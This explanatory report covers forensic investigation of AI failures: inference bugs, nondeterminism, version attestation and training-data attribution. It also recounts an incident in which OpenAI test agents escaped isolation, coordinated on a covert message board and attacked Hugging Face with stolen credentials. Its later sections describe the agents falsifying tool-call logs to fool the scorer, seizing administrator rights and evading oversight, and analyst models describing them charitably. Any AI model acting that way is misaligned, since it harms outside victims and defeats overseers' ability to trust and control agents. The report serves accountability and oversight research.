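| A compiler fault could remove the likeliest next word | From 25 or 26 August; reversed between 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5; perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 only |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. At that rate, an outside tester who sent 100 separate requests in early August would have had a 45 percent chance of never encountering it. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic among servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong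 servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had problems throughout while others noticed nothing.

Users had been complaining since early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Its benchmarks didn't detect the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the traffic change. Anthropic's privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, particularly those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so engineers had few examples to examine.

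The compiler fault took the most investigation. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token was sometimes excluded, and they added a workaround. They later found that two parts of the calculation used different levels of precision. In August 2025 they fixed this and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

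Whether the fault occurred also depended on what the chip had just calculated and whether debugging tools were on, so switching on extra recording could have made it disappear. Engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that triggered the fault on the Google chips Anthropic was using but gave correct results on ordinary processors. This is good causal evidence because only the hardware and its compiler changed.

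The evidence is weaker for the other models. A status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by a bug from 26 August. Three days later, Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3. According to the postmortem of 17 September, the reports about Opus 3 were consistent with the compiler fault, and engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of the faulty deployment, so anyone relying on it in a dispute should ask for the deployment log.

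### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026, after weeks of complaints about Claude Code. The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to cut delays, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to make answers shorter, found that this hurt code quality, and withdrew it four days later.

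Neither Anthropic's staff nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. InfoQ (2026) reports that employees used different builds from the public, that the memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality from the prompt changes.

Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, had better material: 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. She could show from the transcripts alone that the behaviour had changed, but the public learned of the three separate causes only when Anthropic explained them. InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for those faults, though Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in her analysis.

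### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even if a provider kept every old version, an investigator could send the same prompt to the same model and get a different answer. Chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, and the "temperature" setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should never vary, but on most hosted services it still does.

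The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100 and seven 0.4s. If it adds the 0.4s to 100 one at a time, it rounds 100.4 back to 100 each time and ends with 100. If it splits the eight numbers into two groups of four, the first group comes to 100 and the second to 1.6, and the total of 101.6 rounds to 102. If this total is the score of one possible next word and another word scores 101, the order of addition determines which word scores higher.

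Servers process many users' requests together in batches. When a batch is small, the software may split each sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy. When it is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. The two methods can round the same sum differently. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so one user's request can affect the rounding in the calculations behind another user's answer.

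*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, set out this explanation. It showed that a graphics chip repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time, although many engineers had blamed the varying answers on processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. The whole server would also give the same results if it received the same set of requests, but no single user controls what other users send.

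The lab then sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels (the chip programs that do the additions) with versions that always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

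In its speed test on a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

These differences are often harmless, as with the two birthplaces, which are both correct. However, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5 percent. In an agent's work, one different word early on could lead to a different tool call. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that variable behaviour can provide plausible deniability, because an attack is harder to tell from a harmful answer that occurred by chance.

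### What repeatable answers cost now

The widely used open-source programs for serving language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer the fix as an optional mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the lab's work. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts SGLang's slowdown at about 34 percent, but it mixes up the two models in the lab's experiments, so I would treat its figures with some care.

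Some slowdowns are worse than the average. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable answers forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 percent. The paper suggests generating answers quickly, checking them and redoing only the parts that fail. According to *CoRun* (2026), multiplication with the special kernels can be up to 36.2 times slower. It keeps the ordinary kernels and schedules requests in batches of fixed shapes. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and shape of the batch.

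*CoRun* reports that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result regardless of its position in a batch, as long as the batch's shape stays the same. If that holds, an investigator replaying an answer would need a record of each batch's shape but not of the other users' conversations in it. A record of shapes would be much easier to justify keeping than a record of those conversations.

By November 2026, making outputs repeatable slowed models down far less than before. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels already add in a consistent order, and that outputs vary because servers choose among kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes those choices in advance. On models with up to 70 billion weights, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. Repeatability is guaranteed only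 while the provider keeps the chosen settings, so an investigator would need a record of them too.

The existing repeatable modes also don't always give repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared, bit by bit, the raw scores that a server calculates for the next token. On Llama3.1-8B, the scores from vLLM's repeatable mode matched in every test. On the smaller Gemma3-4B, both programs' modes had mismatches in every category.

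In one test, which resembles what an investigator with a transcript would do, Qin and colleagues generated a response, fed the prompt and response back into the model, and compared the scores at each position. A model processes a finished text much faster than it generates one, so this is the quick way to check an old answer. On Gemma3-4B, the scores from vLLM's repeatable mode matched at 5 of 384 positions with one method of calculation and at 192 with another. A mismatch in the scores may not change any words, and Qin and colleagues don't regard it as necessarily a bug. But a court would need to know that an exact match is not always available, even from software designed for repeatability.

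Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and has a formal mathematical proof. The proof assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. Anthropic's third fault was in a compiler, though not the one Vosti relies on.

That fault also shows why a repeatable replay can be the wrong test. It appeared only at certain batch sizes. An investigator who replayed the conversation alone, or with kernels never used in production, might have got a clean answer every time.

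### Stating which version answered

All of this assumes that someone can identify the system that produced the answer. That requires version attestation, which the regulator in the financial advice example lacked. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want the attestation to cover the model version and settings, any retrieved documents, and the surrounding server software. In the 2025 and 2026 cases the model name stayed the same through every change, so a record of the name would not have shown which version produced an answer.

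| Change | Field that could have revealed it |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Hash of the weights |
| GPT-4o emergency patch | Hash of the system prompt |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | Type of server |
| Claude's stray characters | Server configuration |
| Claude's compiler fault | Versions of the token-picking code and the compiler |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning | Reasoning setting |
| Claude Code's forgetfulness | Version of Claude Code; hash of the text the model received |
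| Claude Code's shorter answers | Hash of the system prompt |

Only the first of these changes involved new weights. For every answer, a provider could give the user a signed receipt to keep, containing these fields, the time, and a hash of the prompt and the response. Providers would need a shared schema so that a regulator could read receipts from several of them, but they would not need a shared store of conversations.

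Such a receipt identifies the system but doesn't show whether a change to it was harmful, because a harmless correction changes a hash as completely as a disastrous one. As with the loan record, a replay would also need the archived model and software, not just their hashes. A provider could also sign a receipt for one model and answer with a cheaper one.

### Checking the statement

A checker can catch a false receipt by running the model again. It feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the stated model and tests whether each token was the most likely choice, or close to it. The test needs this tolerance because of rounding, so in the example with scores of 100 and 102, the checker would have to accept either word. Xin and colleagues found that recalculating text from an ordinary server matched only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of the tokens exactly, so many honest providers would fail without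 a tolerance. But if the tolerance is generous, a provider could serve a slightly compressed copy of the model and still pass. If the original answer used random sampling, the checker also needs the random seed. Without it, the checker can show only that each word was plausible.

Re-computation works on very large models because it uses the same software that serves them to users. But the auditor has to have the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic treat as their most valuable secret, so the auditor would probably have to work on the provider's premises.

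Secure hardware lets an outsider check which system is running without receiving the model's weights. Certain processors can run software in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved system's hash. The model runs at full size, and most of the overhead comes from encrypting data on its way in and out.

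The outsider has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that nobody with physical access has broken into the chip. A valid signature also doesn't mean that the software works. If the token-picking code with Anthropic's compiler fault had been the approved version, a sealed chip would still have produced a valid signature for it. The scheme would be harder to use with Claude, because Anthropic runs it on three families of chips and spreads each model across tens of chips or more, all of which would need to support the scheme.

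A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It lets a provider prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The provider first rewrites the model as a long series of additions and multiplications, which together form a function *C*. It then proves that it knows secret weights *w* for which

C(x, w) = y

where *x* is the input and *y* the output. The checker sees only *x*, *y* and a short proof.

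In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) timed several proof methods on small neural networks, using a computer with eight processor cores. The largest network they report results for is LeNet5, a classic design for recognising handwritten digits.

| Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
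| GKR | 0.33 seconds | 0.09 seconds | 46 kilobytes |
| SNARK | 18.8 seconds | 0.61 seconds | 0.8 kilobytes |
| ezkl | 65.7 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 767 kilobytes |

A fourth method, STARK, took about 43 minutes to produce a proof for a simpler network, though checking that proof took only a hundredth of a second. LeNet5 has roughly 60,000 weights, and Qwen3-235B has about four million times as many. The timings don't scale up in any simple way, since GKR was almost 200 times as fast as ezkl on the same network. The tests also don't cover the proof methods that cryptographers have designed specifically for language models. Still, nothing in the results suggests that it would be practical for a provider to produce a proof for every chatbot answer.

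Scaramuzza and colleagues motivate their work with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected laboratory tests and cut their emissions during them. Their own example, an audit of a bank's credit model, seems open to the same trick. The bank proves that the approved model produced the right output for an input chosen for the audit, but it could use a different model on its customers the next day. To prevent this, the bank would have to produce a proof for each real decision, or record a hash of each one and let the auditor pick some at random to check afterwards.

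| | Re-computation | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker needs | The weights, settings and a second run | The chip's signature and the approved hash | The proof and a key for checking it |
| Cost | The second run, plus 4 to 17 percent more time per token for exact matches with Xin and colleagues' method | Special chips and encryption | 0.3 to 66 seconds of proving for LeNet5 |
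| Model size | 70 billion weights in Xin and colleagues' tests | Large models, if every chip supports it | About 60,000 weights in Scaramuzza and colleagues' tests |
| What remains unproved | That the provider made no substitution within the tolerance | That the chip is secure and the software free of faults | That customers got the same model as the auditor |

Producing a proof for each refusal looks practical today when a small model scores loans. For a chatbot, recomputing a sample of the outputs seems more realistic, at least where an auditor can access the weights.

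### Tracing a behaviour to its training

Even with perfect attestation, an investigator of the GPT-4o update would know only which model flattered people. To find out how the model came to do so, the investigator has to examine its training.

The easiest approach is to run the same prompts many times on the versions of the model from before and after an update, and count how often each version flatters. This can show that the flattery began with the update. OpenAI may be able to go further, because it tests many training adjustments independently before combining them. If it kept the models from those tests, it could check each one for flattery without training new models.

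Comparing the weights directly is less informative, because further training typically shifts a very large number of them slightly, and investigators can't tell from a changed number what it does. The comparison works better for detecting tampering, where an investigator checks a deployed model against a known good copy. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also mention fingerprinting methods that help establish whether one model derives from another.

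Another approach is to search a model's training text for passages that match its answer word for word. OLMoTrace, a tool from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's own OLMo models. This works because the institute publishes that text. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so an outsider can't run the same search on ChatGPT or Claude.

A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from that document. It may equally have learned it from many others, or from paraphrases that an exact search would miss. "Queens, New York" must appear in many documents about Feynman, but no document explains why eight answers out of 1,000 had "New York City" instead, since rounding caused the difference. Text search would probably be useless for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI mainly suspects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which contain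 no flattering sentence to find.

Influence methods, a kind of training-data attribution, give each training example a score. The standard formula asks what would happen if the developer removed example *z* from a training set of *n* examples:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(q) is the model's error on the output *q*, which is low when the model assigns that output a high probability. ∇L(z) gives the direction in which the example pushed the weights, and ∇L(q) measures how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. H describes how quickly the error on the training data as a whole rises when the weights move away from their trained values. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers use approximations.

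Testing training examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose a toy model's tendency to flatter is the average of ten training ratings, eight of which are 1 and two of which are 6, and it flatters whenever the average exceeds 1.5. The average is 2, so the model flatters. The formula estimates that removing one of the sixes would lower the average by 0.4, to 1.6. Actually removing it gives 14 divided by 9, or about 1.56. The estimate is close, and both figures are still above 1.5, so an investigator testing one example at a time would conclude that neither six made the difference. Removing both lowers the average to 1, and the flattery stops.

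Anyone who poisons a training set is likely to add many similar examples, so this problem is realistic. The opposite mistake is also possible, where an example gets a high score because it resembles the output, even though the model would have behaved the same way without it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat these methods as indicators rather than automatic proof of causality. They also advise keeping open the possibility that nobody attacked the system, which was apparently the case with both GPT-4o and Claude.

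Retraining can establish whether the suspect data caused the behaviour. The developer removes that data, keeps everything else the same, trains the model again and checks whether the behaviour is gone. Because training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, the developer needs several runs with the suspect data and several without. The difference between the two groups has to be larger than the variation within them.

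OpenAI could test its suspected causes of the chatbot's flattery by repeating only a late stage of training, which starts from a finished base model. Repeating all of a large model's training to settle a dispute would be extremely expensive. The company named three candidate changes, involving user ratings, memory and fresher data, and said there were others. Testing every combination of those three would take eight versions of the model, before any repeats. If the flattery appeared in all four versions that used the ratings and in none of the rest, the ratings would be the cause. If it appeared only when ratings and memory were both present, OpenAI's guess about a harmful combination would be right. Either result would depend on a reliable test for flattery, which OpenAI did not have when it launched the update.

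## Investigating the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and had meant to isolate them from one another. They got out of the test environment through weaknesses in OpenAI's internal software, and about 1,200 of them also used that software to exchange messages. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and flaws in its systems. Some agents put false entries in the records of their own actions. Judging by their written reasoning, most of the attackers were trying to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, because many of the exercises were impossible to solve. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

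*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how three researchers investigated the agents during six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had an enormous amount of text from hundreds of agents, and they often could understand one agent's action only by reading a message from another.

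### What OpenAI handed over

All the records came from OpenAI's own store, and the investigators received them in stages.

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million |

Agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. When the investigators put the pieces back together, the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

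Each transcript gives approximate start and end times for the agent's run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it didn't have the time and computing power to reconstruct those timestamps.

Some evidence was lost before anyone knew there would be an investigation. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the internal software that later carried the message board, and OpenAI's security staff began looking into it the next day. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software, which erased all the messages agents had left there. It restarted the experiments on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the switch, in which an agent comes across an earlier message board. Replacing the software was a sensible repair, but a copy of the old one would have been useful to investigators.

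### Matching messages to agents

The board had no logins, so any agent could post under any name. One agent apologised for accidentally impersonating another. On the last day of the period, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but they signed only 429. For nearly all the others, the investigators had to identify the author by finding the transcript that recorded the message being written.

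The investigators also used this matching to work out what the messages meant. Agents wrote in dense abbreviations, and the investigators at first thought PHASEONE was a stage in a large project. After reading more transcripts, they found that it was the name of an agent that assigned work to others. They then traced its influence through the board and found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received an assignment that originated with it.

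The investigators also used matching to estimate how much was missing. OpenAI had chosen the first roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and could match only three of those to the transcripts. OpenAI searched again and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set of transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

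After that result, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set, which it had selected with a simple search for any agent that used the board. They repeated the test with another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and one remained unexplained. (Their breakdown of the six adds up to seven, so they probably counted one message twice.) Two of the six came from an agent whose container, the closed-off software environment where it ran commands, had reset to an earlier state and wiped its recent history. The agent's later reasoning mentions messages it did not remember sending.

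The investigators conclude that agents in their dataset account for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%", because if the true figure were 95 percent, a sample of 100 messages would still have at most one unattributed message about 4 percent of the time. The investigators also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself, with the rest missing because of resets and files that end too early. They found 93 of 100 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 86 and 97 percent.

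The sample came from the main board, so the test can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. Agents also passed messages through other parts of the same software and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the messages within that software, a figure that Wijk and colleagues found plausible but did not check carefully.

### Rebuilding the times

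Agents sometimes received the time by accident, for instance when a web server included it in a reply. The investigators collected these times and spaced the steps that fell between them evenly.

Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. The method spreads the 30 minutes evenly over the 60 steps and puts step 120 at 10:10. But if step 101 was a command that ran for 20 minutes, the other 59 steps took only the remaining ten minutes, and step 120 happened at about 10:23.

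To measure such errors, the investigators hid one known reading at a time and predicted it from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 percent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. Known readings tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where times are easy to predict. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten that the investigators had read directly from a clock were right to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were right to within a few minutes.

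That is accurate enough for a timeline of the attack, which grew over many hours, but often too coarse to tell which of two agents did something first. For example, three agents seem to have falsified records of tool calls before the agent whose technique the others adopted. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the earlier attempts didn't spread, and one explanation they suggest is that the times are wrong.

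### Classifying the activity with AI

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person around 100 hours to read. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour. For every stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model summarised the highest-rated examples and a random selection. The investigators then read selected passages themselves. OpenAI raised its usual limits so that they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for free. An outside investigator with the same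 files but without such help might be unable to read them.

| Question | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents joined the attack? | About 700 | Includes preparation, such as looking for credentials |
| Why did they join? | Of 100 that joined around the peak, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts | The investigators had no time to inspect the classifications closely |
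| How many transcripts contain false tool-call records? | At least 96 | The search missed some known cases |
| How many agents considered warning a person? | Three to six, none of which did | The search flagged ten, and some were false alarms |
| Did agents try to deceive people? | Rarely, and the evidence was mostly weak | The AI analysts tended to describe agents charitably |

The investigators also used simpler searches for text patterns to sort the board's entries into types, but these made mistakes too. One search flagged 351 messages as automatic reports about the scorer, and the investigators expect most to be false positives. A more ambitious attempt to assign each message to a project couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with transcripts from tricking the scorer, so they merged the two categories.

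The size of the attack is probably the most dependable result, because agents wrote openly about what they were doing and the investigators could check their transcripts against the board. The agents' motives are less certain. About 60 percent of the 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 percent were seeking solutions or transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues say these two aims were often hard to tell apart.

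### False entries in the transcripts

Agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call in about 7 percent of the transcripts. In one test, a command that should have printed the word REAL appears in the transcript with the output SPOOFTEST.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to mislead the automated scorer. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which helped the investigators. After the SPOOFTEST result, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the trick had worked, so the transcript contains both the false output and an explanation of why it is false.

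All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Larger or subtler ones would have been harder to find, and they don't rule them out. They doubt there were many, mainly because agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and those stages should have left traces. They also saw no announcement of such a success on the board, though they didn't search for one thoroughly. The argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but it would be weaker for agents that had practised for months.

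A hash chain would not have exposed these entries, because the output was already false when the system logged it. A second record, made on a machine the agents couldn't reach, would have allowed a comparison. An opinion piece on agent incidents in Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that a separate layer of software should record why each action was allowed, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own reasoning. In October, METR called for companies to treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security, according to its *Updates* page.

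The board's records have a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers the board ran on, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never succeed. But the investigators' transcripts end on 13 July, so they couldn't check what agents did with those rights after that. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way.

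### Errors by the AI analysts

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could, but the reports were long, hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In one case, the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. In another, it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

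The AI analyst's descriptions also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face and described the change as harmless diagnostics. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that the agent's description was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

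Another concern is that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the investigators used to analyze it. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but aren't confident that they would have caught any. They also worry that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another could have made the model more inclined to cover for them.

These problems make the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people one of the least secure, because an analyst that excuses agents will mostly err towards underreporting deception. Errors in counting messages, by contrast, could go in either direction, and a person can recount a sample. The finding on deception does match what OpenAI's researchers told the investigators, but OpenAI was also using automated monitoring to look for deception, and that work was still under way.

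One inexpensive check would be to give the same passages to a model from another developer and have people read the ones where the two models disagree. Another would be to mix in passages with known deception and count how many the analyst finds. In an accidental version of this test, the search for false tool calls missed one by the agent that had founded the message board. Neither check would make AI analysis as good as careful human reading. According to Wijk and colleagues, a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but people could not have covered this much material in the time available.

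### What stayed out of reach

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators couldn't query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

| Out of reach | What this left open |
|---|---|
| The main model | Whether it would behave the same way again, or do worse in other circumstances |
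| Direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure | Whether OpenAI held relevant records that the investigators didn't know to request |
| The training history | How the behaviour arose |
| Events before 26 June | How agents had used improvised message boards during training since May |
| Events after 13 July | How agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems |
| Attacks on unrelated targets | Whether agents used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face |
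| OpenAI's safeguards and response | Whether the company could have stopped the attack, and whether its planned fixes would work |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, the investigators had grey-box access with unusually rich logs. They produced a detailed account but couldn't attempt a replay without the main model.

OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour, but they had only limited evidence for a causal finding. The explanation is plausible because ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and the transcripts show agents searching for ways to cheat after concluding that their exercise was impossible. To test it, someone would have to run the same model on a version with only solvable exercises and see whether the agents still cheated. Even that test wouldn't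 explain why agents that gave up on an exercise went on to attack another company, or why several risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the other agents.

The account also has gaps. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. A log of when and why OpenAI's systems or staff stopped each run would presumably settle this.

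### OpenAI's control over the investigation

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase the others they used. OpenAI also withheld details of how it had trained and used the main model.

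Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, object that nobody has examined the incident without OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and could bring in specialists such as METR. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) accused the company of taking steps to limit independent accountability. He asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see, and how it had overlooked nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks.

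Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made its researchers available for questions. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more data. They accepted no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while drafting they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage others from inviting investigators. They say this influenced their judgement on editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

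The objection to redaction seems the weaker of the two, because the report opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If it had, the authors could have changed that statement to warn readers. Readers still have to trust the authors' judgement of what was important.

OpenAI's control of the scope is harder to defend. A statement about redactions can't make up for questions the investigators never got to ask. The excluded questions include some of the most damaging for OpenAI, such as whether its safeguards were adequate and how its training produced the behaviour. The question OpenAI added, about ExploitGym, could shift some of the blame to a benchmark that others had developed. The scope may have been narrow because six days would not have been enough to study the training, but OpenAI also set that time limit.

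The change in coverage between the second and third visits supports both sides, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to correct a serious gap and that its first selection held less than a third of the relevant activity. The investigators could measure the gap only because they already had the whole message board. With the transcripts alone, they might have confidently published an account based on the wrong 285 agents.

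### Two companies' records of one attack

Hugging Face and OpenAI each published an account of its own. The two companies had seen different parts of the attack.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Activity on its own systems | Agents' transcripts, the message board and its own infrastructure |
| What it reported | About 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days | Stolen credentials on four other platforms; improvised message boards since May; further intrusions into its own systems after 13 July |
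| What it could least easily find out | Who ran the agents, and why they attacked | Everything that happened inside Hugging Face |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives the figures for Hugging Face's actions and the four other platforms. Divided among 700 agents, 17,600 actions would average about 25 each. Most of the planning and discussion happened on OpenAI's side, where Hugging Face couldn't see it.

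The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but after reading their reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. It would have been hard to settle this from Hugging Face's logs, because an agent looking for solutions and one looking for the scorer's code might download the same files. The investigators relied partly on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the intrusion, so their report is not an independent check on those details.

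Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reports. The trail was confusing because the agents had routed part of the attack through a machine that an unrelated customer rented from Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face had followed the trail to that machine by 13 July, when it got Modal to lock the agents out. Some earlier requests had come directly from an OpenAI server, and Hugging Face had rejected them as automated traffic. If it logged the rejected requests, it may have had a clue to the agents' origin before the break-in.

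OpenAI had transcripts that mentioned Hugging Face by name, but apparently nobody connected them with Hugging Face's evidence until a week after the attack had ended. A shared schema for agents' outgoing requests could have helped. If OpenAI had recorded the time, destination and responsible agent for each request, and Hugging Face had logged incoming requests in a compatible format, the two companies could have compared their lists without putting everything in a shared store. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving every agent a unique identity and a named owner. That would have helped OpenAI search its own records, but Hugging Face would still have seen the names of the people whose credentials the agents had stolen.

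Other incidents in the same article show how much depends on someone noticing. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency responsible, didn't hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. If the agency kept logs for only 30 days, its logs of the intrusion would have been erased by then.

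### METR's plan for finding root causes

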